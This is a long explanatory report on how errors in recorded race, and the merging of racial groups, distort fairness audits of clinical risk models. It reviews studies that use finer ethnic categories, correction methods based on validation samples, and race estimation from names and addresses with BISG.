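Epidemiologists identified this problem decades ago in studies that divide people into exposed and unexposed groups. Their usual rule is that non-differential error makes an effect look smaller. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* repeats the rule but adds "with some exceptions".

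Flegal and colleagues and Wacholder and colleagues described one exception in 1991. Suppose researchers estimate how much of a chemical each person has inhaled, with random errors unrelated to who is ill, and then call everyone above a certain level "exposed". People just above the cutoff will often be misclassified, while those far above it almost never will be. If the chemical causes disease, people just above the cutoff are also ill less often than those far above it. The misclassified exposed people are therefore healthier than exposed people in general, so the classification errors are related to the disease. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* gives the same explanation for studies of diet.

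In a fairness audit, the line between White and non-White acts as the cutoff. The Asian patients in the example resemble people just above it because the hospital misclassifies them more often. The resemblance is only arithmetic, since race has no underlying scale. In both cases, a broad class contains people who differ in their risk of misclassification and their outcomes.

*A Simulation Study of Categorizing Continuous Exposure Variables Measured with Error*, which concerns autism research, tested how large the effect becomes. The two-class label tended to identify exposed people more reliably if they had the condition, and unexposed people more reliably if they did not. This difference grew with the strength of the true association and the size of the measurement errors, and was greatest when the cutoff was near either end of the scale. In an audit, the false gap likewise grows as the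 merged groups differ more in their FNRs and record quality.

Dosemeci and colleagues described a related exception in 1990. With more than two classes, even non-differential error can make some effects look larger. *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust*, a critical review, adds that this is especially likely when the errors move people between classes that are not next to each other. The review was responding to researchers who had argued that errors in their exposure data would mostly have weakened their results. Auditors who report several racial groups face the same problem. In the previous section's example, recording Hispanic patients as White created a gap between White and Black patients. Reporting each group separately removes the errors that merging adds, but the remaining errors may not shrink every gap.

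### Why the AUROC of a merged group is not an average

A merged group's FNR is a weighted average of its subgroups' FNRs, because the model either misses or catches each patient with the disease. The AUROC doesn't average this way because it compares pairs of patients, so it has no value for a single patient. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) makes the same distinction between performance measures.

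When an auditor merges two groups, this creates new pairs with one patient from each group. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) shows that the overall AUROC is a weighted sum of the results for each kind of pair, including pairs that cross groups. Each weight is the first group's share of patients with the condition multiplied by the second group's share of patients without it.

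Suppose a non-White group consists only of Black and Asian patients, and a model's AUROC is 0.80 within each subgroup. The model usually gives Black patients higher scores than Asian patients, so it ranks a sick Black patient above a healthy Asian patient 94% of the time, but a sick Asian patient above a healthy Black patient only 55% of the time. At one hospital, Black patients make up half of the group's sick patients and half of its healthy patients. At another, they make up 70% of the sick patients and 30% of the healthy ones.

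| Pair | Correctly ranked | Weight, first hospital | Weight, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick Black, healthy Black | 0.80 | 25% | 21% |
| Sick Asian, healthy Asian | 0.80 | 25% | 21% |
| Sick Black, healthy Asian | 0.94 | 25% | 49% |
| Sick Asian, healthy Black | 0.55 | 25% | 9% |
| Merged AUROC | | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The merged AUROC is lower than either group's own AUROC at the first hospital and higher at the second. If the AUROC for White patients is also 0.80, the audit will show a disadvantage for non-White patients at the first hospital and an advantage at the second, although the model ranks patients equally well within all three groups. Merging could not create an FNR gap this way, because a merged FNR always lies within the range of the individual groups' FNRs.

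Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its value for a population is a weighted average of its values for the parts. Matos and colleagues examine this property in a second paper, *Collapsibility of performance metrics in clinical predictive AI* (2026). *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) cites that paper among recent work on why the AUROC is not collapsible. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) notes that inconsistent rankings between clusters can lower the overall AUC even when the model does well within each cluster.

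The pairs that cross groups may reveal a real fault in the model. At the first hospital, the disease is equally common in Black and Asian patients, so giving Black patients higher scores is unjustified. At the second, Black patients have the disease more often, and the merged AUROC is high partly because the model separates the two groups. But a White/non-White audit counts how the model ranks Black patients against Asian patients while leaving out how it ranks either group against White patients.

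A score can look about equally accurate when it ranks people within each group but make very uneven errors when it compares people from different groups. Kallus and Zhou trained a score on the COMPAS data to predict who would not reoffend. Its AUROC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among White defendants, so it seemed slightly better for Black defendants. But it ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a White defendant who committed a violent offense only 60% of the time. With the races reversed, the figure was 81%. In heart data from the Framingham study, their model had an AUROC of 0.768 for both men and women, but when it compared a man with a woman, the figure was 0.795 in one direction and 0.737 in the other.

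Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, propose one figure per group that includes such pairs. Their group-level AUROC uses every pair in which at least one patient belongs to the group. They argue that it suits clinical practice because hospitals usually apply the same threshold to everyone, so a patient's score matters in relation to all other patients. They tested it on PREVENT, a published equation for cardiovascular risk, with the records of 166,088 American patients:

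| Group | Within-group AUROC | Group-level AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 |

By the usual measure, PREVENT ranked Asian patients slightly better than the others, but by the new one it ranked them much worse. The researchers also calculated a concordance index, a similar measure that accounts for when each event happened. Its within-group values were again nearly equal, but its group-level value was highest for Asian patients, at 0.840, compared with 0.765 for Black and 0.767 for White patients. The article calls the two sets of results "related but not identical", although they lead to opposite conclusions about Asian patients. The results are good evidence that within-group figures leave something out, but they don't reliably show which group PREVENT serves worse.

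A group-level AUROC also depends on who else is in the data. Asian patients made up 9.4% of the test set. If the disease were equally common in all groups, only about 5% of the pairs involving an Asian patient would consist of two Asian patients. The rest would compare an Asian patient with someone from another group, so the group's AUROC could change at a hospital with a different mix of patients. This is one reason to expect AUROCs to differ between hospitals even when no groups are merged. *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, by van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, lists differences in patient population among the factors that affect a model's AUROC, along with the standard of care and the way hospitals define the model's inputs.

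The right AUROC for an audit depends on how the hospital uses the scores. Movahhedrad and colleagues note that an average of the groups' separate AUROCs is appropriate when people are ranked only against others in their own group, and a pooled AUROC is appropriate when everyone is ranked together on one score. The AUROC of a merged non-White group fits neither use. It would be appropriate only if a clinic ranked its non-White patients together and its White patients separately.

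The problem becomes worse when an auditor uses the merged AUROC to choose between two models. Movahhedrad and colleagues constructed a case with three groups of equal size. The first model ranks patients perfectly within each group, but gives everyone in the second group a higher score than anyone in the first, and everyone in the third a higher score still. Its AUROC is 1 in every group but 0.67 when the groups are merged. The second model has an AUROC of 0.71 in every group and in the merged data, so an auditor comparing merged AUROCs would choose it even though the first model ranks patients better within every group.

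They then looked for such reversals in real scores, though not clinical ones. Among 35 methods for estimating how likely a language model's answers were to be wrong, they found 239 pairs in which one method beat the other in all four tasks tested. In 66 of those pairs, the losing method did better under some mix of the tasks. The reversals disappeared when the researchers adjusted the scores so that each method had the same distribution in every task. In a second test, on image recognition, one method won on all four types of image in 15 of 18 comparisons, and it kept its lead under every mix. The risk of a reversal is greatest when a model's scores are much higher in some of the merged groups than in others.

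## What studies with finer categories have found

Merging groups hides a gap only if a model performs differently across those groups. Few researchers have measured whether this happens. Many hospital records use only broad categories such as Asian, and researchers with finer labels often merge them before checking for fairness. *Enhancing substance use detection in clinical notes with large language models*, for example, combined labels as specific as Puerto Rican into broad groups for its fairness analysis.

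### Twenty-six groups in one emergency department

Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, ran the most detailed of these tests. They used 418,000 visits by 201,000 adults to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients there could choose a broad category such as "Asian" or a narrower one such as "Asian - Chinese". The researchers sorted them into four coarse groups and 26 granular ones:

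| Coarse group | Patients who chose only the coarse category | Patients in narrower groups |
|---|---|---|
| White | 117,403 | Other European 4,221; Russian 2,041; Brazilian 820; Eastern European 611; Portuguese 586 |
| Black | 25,496 | Cape Verdean 2,677; African 2,349; Caribbean 1,574 |
| Hispanic | 2,019 | Puerto Rican 4,169; Dominican 3,060; Guatemalan 991; Mexican 671; Salvadoran 633; Colombian 595; South American 496; Honduran 357; Central American 306; Cuban 250 |
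| Asian | 4,997 | Chinese 4,027; Indian 859; Southeast Asian 828; Korean 500 |

Four of the 26 groups consist of patients who chose only a coarse category. These patients account for about 80% of the visits, so the study has no finer information about most of its patients.

The researchers tested five risk scores. Two were published formulas based on vital signs and age, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) and Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage (CART). The other three were models that they trained themselves on 64 items of patient information, one for each outcome:

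- admission to the hospital (about 45% of visits)
- death in the hospital or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours (6%)
- a return to the emergency department within 72 hours (3%)

They measured the FNR, the FPR, the AUROC and the AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value across all thresholds.

With only 250 Cuban patients, a score's error rate for that group could easily differ from its rate for all Hispanic patients by chance. To estimate the effect of chance, Movva and colleagues randomly divided the data into training and test sets 1,000 times and recorded how much each group's results varied. NEWS and CART need no training, so for those scores they drew 1,000 random samples from the data instead, a method called bootstrapping. They also applied the Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard of significance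 as the number of comparisons grows. With 100 comparisons, for example, a result needs a p-value below 0.0005 instead of 0.05.

Many differences survived these checks. For the three trained models, the researchers tested 48 combinations of outcome, coarse group and measure. In 34 of them, at least one granular group differed significantly from its coarse group:

| Measure | Combinations with a significant difference |
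|---|---|
| FPR | 12 of 12 |
| FNR | 8 of 12 |
| AUPRC | 8 of 12 |
| AUROC | 6 of 12 |

They then compared the variation between coarse groups with the variation inside them. They calculated the first as the standard deviation of each measure across the four coarse groups, and the second as the standard deviation across the granular groups in each coarse group, averaged over the four. The variation inside coarse groups was larger for 9 of the 12 pairs of outcome and measure, and in some cases more than twice as large.

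Small groups produce noisier estimates, which could inflate the variation inside coarse groups. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison after shrinking the coarse groups to the average size of the granular ones, about 7,000 patients, and the same nine pairs came out larger. This check may not remove the problem entirely, because only two of the 26 granular groups are that large, and estimates for most of the others would still be noisier than those for the reduced coarse groups. The comparison also gives equal weight to the 611 Eastern European patients and the 117,403 who chose only "White", so it measures how much the categories differ without accounting for how many patients the differences affect.

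Brazilian patients, whom the study counts as White, are the clearest example. The models had a significantly lower AUPRC for them than for White patients as a whole on all three outcomes, and the admission model missed a larger share of those who needed admission. A four-group audit would not show this, because Brazilian patients are less than 1% of the White group. Among Hispanic patients, the admission model had a lower AUPRC for South American, Colombian and Mexican patients than for the group as a whole, and a higher one for Salvadoran patients. Korean and Southeast Asian patients were often outliers among Asian patients.

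### Why the models performed differently

Movva and colleagues first tested whether the models performed worse for groups with fewer patients to learn from. For admission and for death or intensive care, they found no significant relationship between group size and any of the four measures. For return visits, group size was related to the AUPRC and the FPR.

Differences in outcome rates explained more. Across the 26 groups, the AUPRC, FPR and FNR were all correlated with the outcome rate, with coefficients between 0.56 and 0.88. For the AUPRC, this is partly a mathematical effect, since a model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the outcome rate. The hospital admitted Brazilian patients less often than other White patients, so their AUPRC would tend to be lower even if the model ranked them equally well. The AUROC has no such link to the outcome rate and was not correlated with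 it, but it still varied significantly in half of the combinations, so something besides the outcome rate must contribute.

One possible explanation is that the groups have different illnesses. Among Asian patients, hypothyroidism was more common in Indian patients and kidney failure was more common in Chinese patients. Among Hispanic patients, hepatitis C was more common in Puerto Rican patients. Black patients who named a narrower group had fewer other illnesses than those who chose only "Black". The researchers suggest that more of the patients who named a narrower group may be immigrants, who are often healthier than people born in the United States.

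The same symptom or test result can also carry a different risk in different groups. To check this, the researchers compared a statistical model in which each predictor had the same effect in every granular group with one in which the effects could differ. The second model fitted significantly better in all four coarse groups, both for admission and for death or intensive care. In three of those groups, patients given the same urgency rating by nurses on arrival had a different risk of death or intensive care depending on their granular group, so the rating may work better for some groups than for others.

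These causes affect which repairs could work. If a developer added a fixed amount to every Brazilian patient's score, the model's error rates for Brazilian patients would change, but its AUROC for them would not, because the scores would still rank those patients in the same order.

### What the Boston study implies for binary codes

The study compares four groups with 26 and does not test a binary code. But a White/non-White code merges three of the four coarse groups, so it hides all the variation within the four groups and some of the variation between them. A binary audit can therefore reveal no more than the four-group audit, and will usually reveal less.

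The study does not show how much worse the binary code would be. For most measures, the researchers found most of the variation inside the coarse groups, so moving from two groups to four would leave much of it hidden. Brazilian patients, for example, would be in the White group under either code. The result should concern auditors who use the standard federal categories as much as those who use binary ones.

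The specific findings may not hold elsewhere, because they come from one hospital and concern emergency care outcomes. Movva and colleagues warn against applying their results for a particular group to other regions. Patients who gave a narrower answer may also differ from those who did not. The researchers found no sign that giving a narrower answer depended on insurance or year of arrival, but their finding about the health of Black patients suggests that the two sets of patients do differ.

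There is less evidence from other kinds of model. *Coarse Race and Ethnicity Labels Mask Granular Underdiagnosis Disparities* (2023) reports that coarse labels hide differences in underdiagnosis by models that read chest X-rays. The most detailed evidence from other health systems concerns heart disease.

### Equations that predict heart disease

American doctors have long used the pooled cohort equations to estimate a patient's 10-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. The equations use a binary race code, with one version for White patients and another for Black patients. According to *Hispanic/Latino ethnic background and genetic ancestry in relation to atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease*, guidelines recommend the White version for Hispanic patients unless the doctor knows or suspects that they have African ancestry. Nobody had validated the equations in separate Asian or Hispanic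 groups when Rodriguez, Chung and colleagues (2019) studied them in northern California for *Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk prediction in disaggregated Asian and Hispanic subgroups*.

The newer PREVENT equations do not use race. Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, tested them on the records of 542,848 members of the Kaiser Permanente health system in Southern California. They divided the average predicted risk of cardiovascular disease by the rate observed over 10 years, so a ratio above 1 means that the equation overestimates risk. The base equation uses standard risk factors such as blood pressure and cholesterol. The full equation can add a blood sugar test, a urine test and a measure of neighborhood deprivation.

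| Group | Predicted / observed risk, base equation | Predicted / observed risk, full equation |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| Chinese | 1.29 | 0.99 |
| Japanese | 1.23 | 0.98 |
| Vietnamese | 1.23 | 0.97 |
| South Asian | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| Filipino | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Other Southeast Asian | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| All Asian | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| White | 0.84 | 0.63 |

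The full equation was more accurate for Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese patients, but the base equation was more accurate for Filipino, South Asian and other Southeast Asian patients, who made up 60% of the Asian patients with a known ethnicity. An auditor who saw only the "All Asian" row would prefer the full equation for all of them, since its value of 0.96 is much closer to 1 than the base equation's 1.18. The comparison is limited because most patients had no result for the blood sugar or urine test.

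The study also shows the danger of combining Asian patients with Pacific Islanders, a common practice in American data. The base equation overestimated risk for Asian patients and underestimated it for Pacific Islanders. Because the study had 14 times as many Asian patients, the ratio for the combined group would be about 1.15, which suggests an overestimate. That figure would hide the underestimate for Pacific Islanders, who had the highest rate of cardiovascular disease of the three main groups after adjustment for age and sex.

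The equations' ability to rank patients varied less. Among the Asian groups, the concordance index ranged from 0.74 for Vietnamese patients to 0.81 for Chinese patients, compared with 0.76 for White patients. Only the index for Chinese patients differed significantly from that for White patients. An auditor who looked only at ranking might reasonably conclude that finer categories were unnecessary.

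*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) tested the base equations on 361,778 patients at Sutter Health in Northern California. The researchers sorted patients into bands by predicted risk and calculated how steeply observed risk rose with predicted risk across the bands. A slope of 1 is ideal, and they interpret a lower slope as overestimation. The slope was 0.84 for all Asian patients, but 0.73 for Chinese patients and 0.99 for Asian Indian patients.

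The equation overestimated risk in every Asian group: the ratio of predicted to observed risk was at least 1.23 in each and reached 1.54 for Chinese patients. The slope for Asian Indian patients was still close to 1, which can happen when every prediction is too high by a similar amount, so an auditor needs both figures.

Both California studies found that the equation overestimates risk for Chinese patients, but the size of the overestimate for Filipino patients differs between them. It was 6% in Au and colleagues' study and at least 23% in Yan and colleagues' data. Part of the difference may come from the length of follow-up. Yan and colleagues appear to have compared 10-year predictions with events over an average of about eight years, which would make the predictions look too high for every group. Au and colleagues used a method that adjusts for patients who left early.

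Finer categories made little difference for Hispanic patients in Yan and colleagues' study. The slopes were 1.01 for Mexican patients, 0.95 for Puerto Rican patients and 1.04 for all other Hispanic patients, and the equations ranked patients about equally well in the three groups. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because the "other" group held half of the Hispanic patients and combined people from many countries. Also, only 44 Puerto Rican patients developed cardiovascular disease, so the 95% confidence interval for their slope runs from 0.54 to 1.36. The study mainly shows that the equations work about as well for Mexican patients as for the remaining Hispanic patients as a group.

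### Binary and finer results for the same model

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) published enough detail in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* to compare a binary audit with a finer one, although none of these studies set out to do so. They studied 4,230 Kaiser Permanente patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer, and built four models to predict whether the cancer would return within three years. The models flagged patients with a predicted risk above 5%.

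The race-neutral model did not use race. The race-sensitive model included race and let its effect vary with cancer stage. The interaction model let the effect of every predictor differ by race, and the stratified approach used a separate model for each group. The table gives the published FNRs. The group labeled Asian also includes Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders.

| Model | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
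|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-neutral | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Race-sensitive | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| Interaction | 8.1% | 8.5% | 10.2% | 7.6% |
| Stratified | 8.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 9.5% |

Khor and colleagues also report how many patients were in each group and how often the cancer returned. Weighting each group's FNR by its approximate number of recurrences gives the result that a White/non-White audit would produce. The same method reproduces each model's published overall FNR to within 0.1 percentage points.

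| Model | Non-White FNR | White/non-White gap | Largest gap between any two of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race-neutral | 10.4% | +7.3 points | 8.9 points |
| Race-sensitive | 6.8% | −1.1 points | 7.6 points |
| Interaction | 9.1% | +1.0 point | 2.6 points |
| Stratified | 8.6% | +0.2 points | 1.2 points |

The binary audit works fairly well for the race-neutral model, hiding only which group has the highest FNR. All three non-White groups had a higher FNR than White patients, so merging them still leaves a large gap in the right direction.

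The binary audit is much more misleading about the race-sensitive model. Adding race appears to almost eliminate the gap, which falls from 7.3 points to about 1 point in the opposite direction. With four groups, the largest gap falls only from 8.9 to 7.6 points. The binary audit misses this because the low FNR for Asian patients offsets the higher one for Hispanic patients. It also makes the race-sensitive and interaction models look about equally fair, although the largest four-group gap is almost three times as wide in the race-sensitive model.

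Coding race as Black/non-Black can also hide most of the gap between Black and White patients. For the race-neutral model, the Black/White gap is 5.2 points, but the Black/non-Black gap is about 1.4 points because the non-Black group includes Hispanic and Asian patients, whom the model also misses more often than White patients.

Differences in the race-neutral model's false positive rates partly cancel when non-White patients are merged into one group. The rate was 69.1% for White patients, 65.0% for Black patients, 70.0% for Hispanic patients and 64.4% for Asian patients. The Black and Asian rates were 4 to 5 points below the White rate, but the Hispanic rate was slightly above it, so the merged non-White rate of about 67% is only 2 points below the White rate.

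These figures show how merging changes one set of results, but they are too imprecise to rank the models with confidence. The cancer returned in only about 61 Asian patients. The race-neutral model missed about six of them and the race-sensitive model about one, so five patients account for the whole change in that group's FNR. For Hispanic patients, the race-neutral model's FNR has a 95% confidence interval of 6.0% to 18.6%.

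*Predicting the onset of internalizing disorders in early adolescence using deep learning* offers a simpler example of how a combined non-White figure can hide a difference. Its model for depression was 92.6% accurate for Black participants and 79.3% accurate for participants of other races, excluding White. The two groups were of similar size, so their combined accuracy would be about 86%, which is too low for Black participants and too high for the others. The study's models for anxiety and for physical symptoms had similar accuracy across racial groups, so combining the groups would have hidden little.

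### The "Other" group and the breast MRI audit

Adding racial categories to an audit does not always make the result easier to interpret. As mentioned earlier, *Bias in Prediction Models to Identify Patients With Colorectal Cancer*, by Lucas, Schootman and colleagues, found that four surgical readmission models failed the four-fifths test only for the small "Other" group. The review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* adds that the FPR, FNR and AUROC differed significantly between racial groups in all four models, so passing the four-fifths test for Black and White patients did not mean that the models made equal errors.

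The "Other" group also had the lowest false positive rate, meaning the models wrongly flagged a smaller share of its patients who were not readmitted. Whether that helps or harms the group depends on what the hospital does with a flag and on how many readmissions the models miss, which the four-fifths test does not measure. Lucas and colleagues treat their results as a sign that the models might lead to unequal care, not as proof.

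Pooling data from different cohorts can also hide a gap between ethnic groups. *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) audited software that outlines breast tumors on MRI scans, using 1,506 scans from four cohorts. It compared the software's outlines with radiologists' outlines and calculated the share of each ethnic group's scans that ranked in the top quarter for overlap. In the pooled data, this share differed by only 3 percentage points between groups, and a statistical test found no significant ethnic difference in overlap. In one cohort, the share differed by 10 points.

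The researchers kept the same ethnic groups throughout, so finer racial categories would not have revealed this difference. An auditor would have to examine each cohort separately to find it. But only about 86 of the 1,506 patients were Asian, and about 51 belonged to the smallest group, "other minority groups". Split across four cohorts, these groups are so small that chance could explain much of a 10-point difference.

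The choice of measure also mattered. When Parikh and colleagues measured the distance between the edges of the two outlines instead of their overlap, the pooled data did show a significant disadvantage for Asian patients. Adjusting for cohort reduced that effect by 64%, so much of it came from differences between the cohorts. The same adjustment reduced the ethnic effect on overlap by only 6%.

### When finer race categories reveal little

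Some models perform about equally well for every group an auditor examines. Adisa (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, trained a model to predict readmission within 30 days at the same Boston hospital that Movva and colleagues studied. In a test set of 62,285 admissions, the results were:

| Group | FNR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
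| White | 38.6% | 0.689 |
| Black | 38.7% | 0.694 |
| Hispanic | 39.5% | 0.684 |
| Asian | 37.2% | 0.683 |
| Other or unknown | 40.5% | 0.690 |

The false negative rate for all non-White patients combined would have to lie between 37.2% and 40.5%, so a White/non-White audit would find a gap of less than 2 percentage points in either direction. Using five groups instead of two therefore adds little here. Adisa concludes that the model is equitable across these five groups, but did not test more granular ones. Movva and colleagues' results from the same hospital, although for different outcomes, are a reason to test granular groups before extending that conclusion to Brazilian or Korean patients.

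Race may also be the wrong characteristic to subdivide. In the study of adolescents, the model for physical symptoms was 83% to 86% accurate in each racial group, but 60.0% accurate for participants from the poorest families and 91.3% accurate for those with a family income of $35,000 to $74,999. An audit by race would have missed that difference, however many racial categories it used.

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) used software to search chest X-rays for groups of images on which a model did badly, without specifying the groups in advance. The search found groups with accuracy below 60%, compared with about 90% for most others. Comparing patients by recorded characteristics revealed no group with accuracy this low. The low-accuracy groups did not correspond closely to sex, age or ethnicity.

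## Correcting an audit when race is recorded with error

An auditor who knows how often the race field is wrong can adjust the audit's results. The best way to measure the error rate is with a validation sample, a subset of patients for whom the auditor has both recorded and self-reported race. Auditors who cannot ask patients sometimes estimate race from names and addresses instead, which introduces different errors.

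### Dividing by the attenuation factor

In the earlier example of 10,000 patients with a disease, the true gap in the FNR between Black and non-Black patients was 10 points, but the audit measured 8.7. To correct this, the auditor draws a random sample of these patients and asks for their race. Suppose that 93.7% of those recorded as Black say they are Black, and 93.1% of those recorded as non-Black say they are not. These are the label predictive values p1 and p0, and dividing by the attenuation factor reverses the shrinkage:

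True gap = measured gap / (p1 + p0 − 1) = 8.7 / 0.868 = 10.0 points

The auditor doesn't need to know what the model predicted for the sampled patients, so a hospital could reuse an old survey of patients with the disease. But the formula assumes non-differential error. In the scenario where the model missed only 10% of the Black patients recorded as non-Black, the measured gap was 17.7 points. The label predictive values are the same as before, so the correction gives 17.7 / 0.868 = 20.4 points, which is further from the true gap of 10 points than the measured gap was.

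The correction can also enlarge a false gap that merging racial groups created. In the earlier example, which merged Black and Asian patients as non-White, the true gap was zero but the audit measured 2.05 points. Dividing by that example's factor of 0.87 raises the false gap to about 2.4 points.

### What the validation sample must contain

An auditor can avoid the assumption by collecting each sampled patient's outcome, model prediction, recorded race and self-reported race. The auditor then calculates the share of Black patients among those the model missed and, separately, among those it caught. The table shows this calculation for the scenario with the 17.7-point gap, using rounded shares.

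| Patients with the disease | Number in the audit | Share who say they are Black | Estimated number of Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as Black, missed | 561 | 96.6% | 542 |
| Recorded as Black, caught | 953 | 91.9% | 876 |
| Recorded as non-Black, missed | 1,639 | 3.6% | 58 |
| Recorded as non-Black, caught | 6,847 | 7.7% | 524 |

The model missed an estimated 600 Black patients and caught 1,400, so their false negative rate is 30%. It missed 1,600 of the remaining 8,000 patients, or 20%. These estimates give the true gap of 10 points, regardless of how the recording errors relate to the predictions.

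If the sample has both race values but no predictions, the auditor can only calculate a range. In their work on noisy group labels, Wang and colleagues describe a method by Kallus, Mao and Zhou that considers every way of dividing the patients that fits the known totals. In this scenario, the model might have missed none of the 582 Black patients recorded as non-Black, or all of them, so the true gap could be anywhere from 1.6 to 43.9 points. For the audit that measured 8.7 points, the range is −5.7 to 36.7, so the auditor could not tell which group the model serves worse.

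### How large the sample must be

Estimating the shares p1 and p0 from a sample adds uncertainty to the corrected gap. With a random sample of 500 of the 10,000 patients, the simple correction could turn the 8.7-point gap into anything from about 9.4 to 10.8 points. The chance error already in the audit is larger, at nearly 3 points in either direction after the correction.

The method that uses predictions is less precise. With 500 sampled patients, its margin of error would be about 5 points, partly because the sample would contain only about three Black patients whom the hospital recorded as non-Black and the model missed. Auditing the sample alone, without the other 9,500 patients, would increase the margin to about 10 points.

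A random sample of 500 is almost useless for a group that makes up 1% of the patients. In the earlier example of such a group, 189 people had the group's label in their records, but only 37% of them belonged to it. The sample would include about nine of the 189, so the corrected gap could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 60 points. Asking all 189 their race would solve most of this problem.

Finding the group's 30 unlabeled members is harder, since they are scattered among 9,811 other patients and a random sample of 500 would include only one or two. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives the same warning about checking labels made by AI. It recommends a stratified sample, in which the researcher samples separately from different parts of the data. A hospital could sample heavily from patients whose race is blank or "other", then weight each sampled patient to compensate. In the Michigan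 system described earlier, those two values accounted for 60 of the 77 Black children without the label.

*Who Is the Regression About?* also found that people who can see the outcome may label cases differently, so the staff who ask about race should not see the patient's outcome or the model's prediction. Patients who do not reply are a harder problem. If a model predicts death, for example, a hospital cannot ask the patients who died, and their relatives might not give the answers the patients would have given.

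### Estimating race from a name and an address

When a hospital cannot ask patients their race, an auditor can estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method combines census data on the racial makeup of the patient's neighborhood and of people who share the patient's surname.

An invented patient named Smith lives in a neighborhood that is 60% Black and 25% White. The surname figures below come from *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023), and the national figures come from *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026). The two sets of figures are from different censuses, which is good enough for an illustration.

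| Group | Share of people named Smith | Share of neighborhood | Share of US population | Surname × neighborhood / US share | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70.9% | 25% | 57.8% | 0.307 | 20.6% |
| Black | 23.1% | 60% | 12.1% | 1.145 | 76.9% |
| Hispanic | 2.4% | 10% | 18.7% | 0.013 | 0.9% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.5% | 2% | 5.9% | 0.002 | 0.1% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.9% | 1% | 0.7% | 0.013 | 0.9% |
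| Multiracial or other | 2.2% | 2% | 4.1% | 0.011 | 0.7% |

The calculation has three steps:

1. For each group, multiply the surname share by the neighborhood share.
2. Divide by the group's share of the national population. Both shares are partly high or low because the group is large or small nationally, and without this step the calculation would count the group's size twice.
3. Divide each result by the total of the column, 1.49, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

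Most people named Smith are White, but this patient has a 77% probability of being Black because of where she lives.

BISG assumes that surname and neighborhood are unrelated within each racial group. Dasanaike and Imai note that this can fail for Asian Americans, because Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese families have different surnames and often live in different places. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023), by Greengard and Gelman, partly relaxes the assumption by using voter files to see which surnames are common where.

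BISG is also weaker for people with rare surnames. The latest census list, released in April 2026, has 156,620 surnames, but about 10% of Americans have a surname that is not on it. For them, standard BISG uses only the racial makeup of their neighborhood. If the invented patient had an unlisted surname, BISG would estimate a 60% probability that she is Black. In North Carolina and Florida, 16% to 18% of Asian voters had unlisted surnames, compared with 6% to 11% of White voters.

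Dasanaike and Imai found that standard BISG's errors for these voters also varied with neighborhood income. It was least accurate for White voters in the poorest neighborhoods and for Black and Hispanic voters in the richest.

One remedy is to convert names into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar names close together, so that a model can estimate race for a name it has never seen. The best version uses the full name and was trained on voter records from four Southern states other than North Carolina. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, it reduced the average error in a neighborhood's estimated Hispanic share from 12.2 to 3.0 percentage points. The error in the American Indian share stayed at 0.8 points.

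### How accurate the estimates are

Wastvedt and colleagues cite the following AUROCs for BISG. Each AUROC is the probability that BISG gives a random member of a group a higher estimate for that group than it gives a random non-member.

| Group | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.95 |
| Asian American or Pacific Islander | 0.94 |
| Black | 0.93 |
| White | 0.93 |
| Multiracial | 0.77 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.61 |

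The estimate for American Indians and Alaska Natives is only slightly better than chance. Even a high AUROC can be misleading, because a method can rank people well and still give most members of a small group a low probability of belonging to it.

Cheng and colleagues show how much this matters in health records. They used 5.18 million patients from a primary care registry with records on 7.7 million people, and estimated race with a version of BISG that adds first names. When they turned the probabilities into a single label for each patient, the results were:

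| Group | Share of patients | Label sensitivity | Label predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 75.5% | 94.5% | 89.3% |
| Hispanic | 12.6% | 81.2% | 78.5% |
| Black | 9.0% | 37.2% | 64.7% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 2.5% | 61.9% | 82.1% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.5% | 5.1% | 24.1% |

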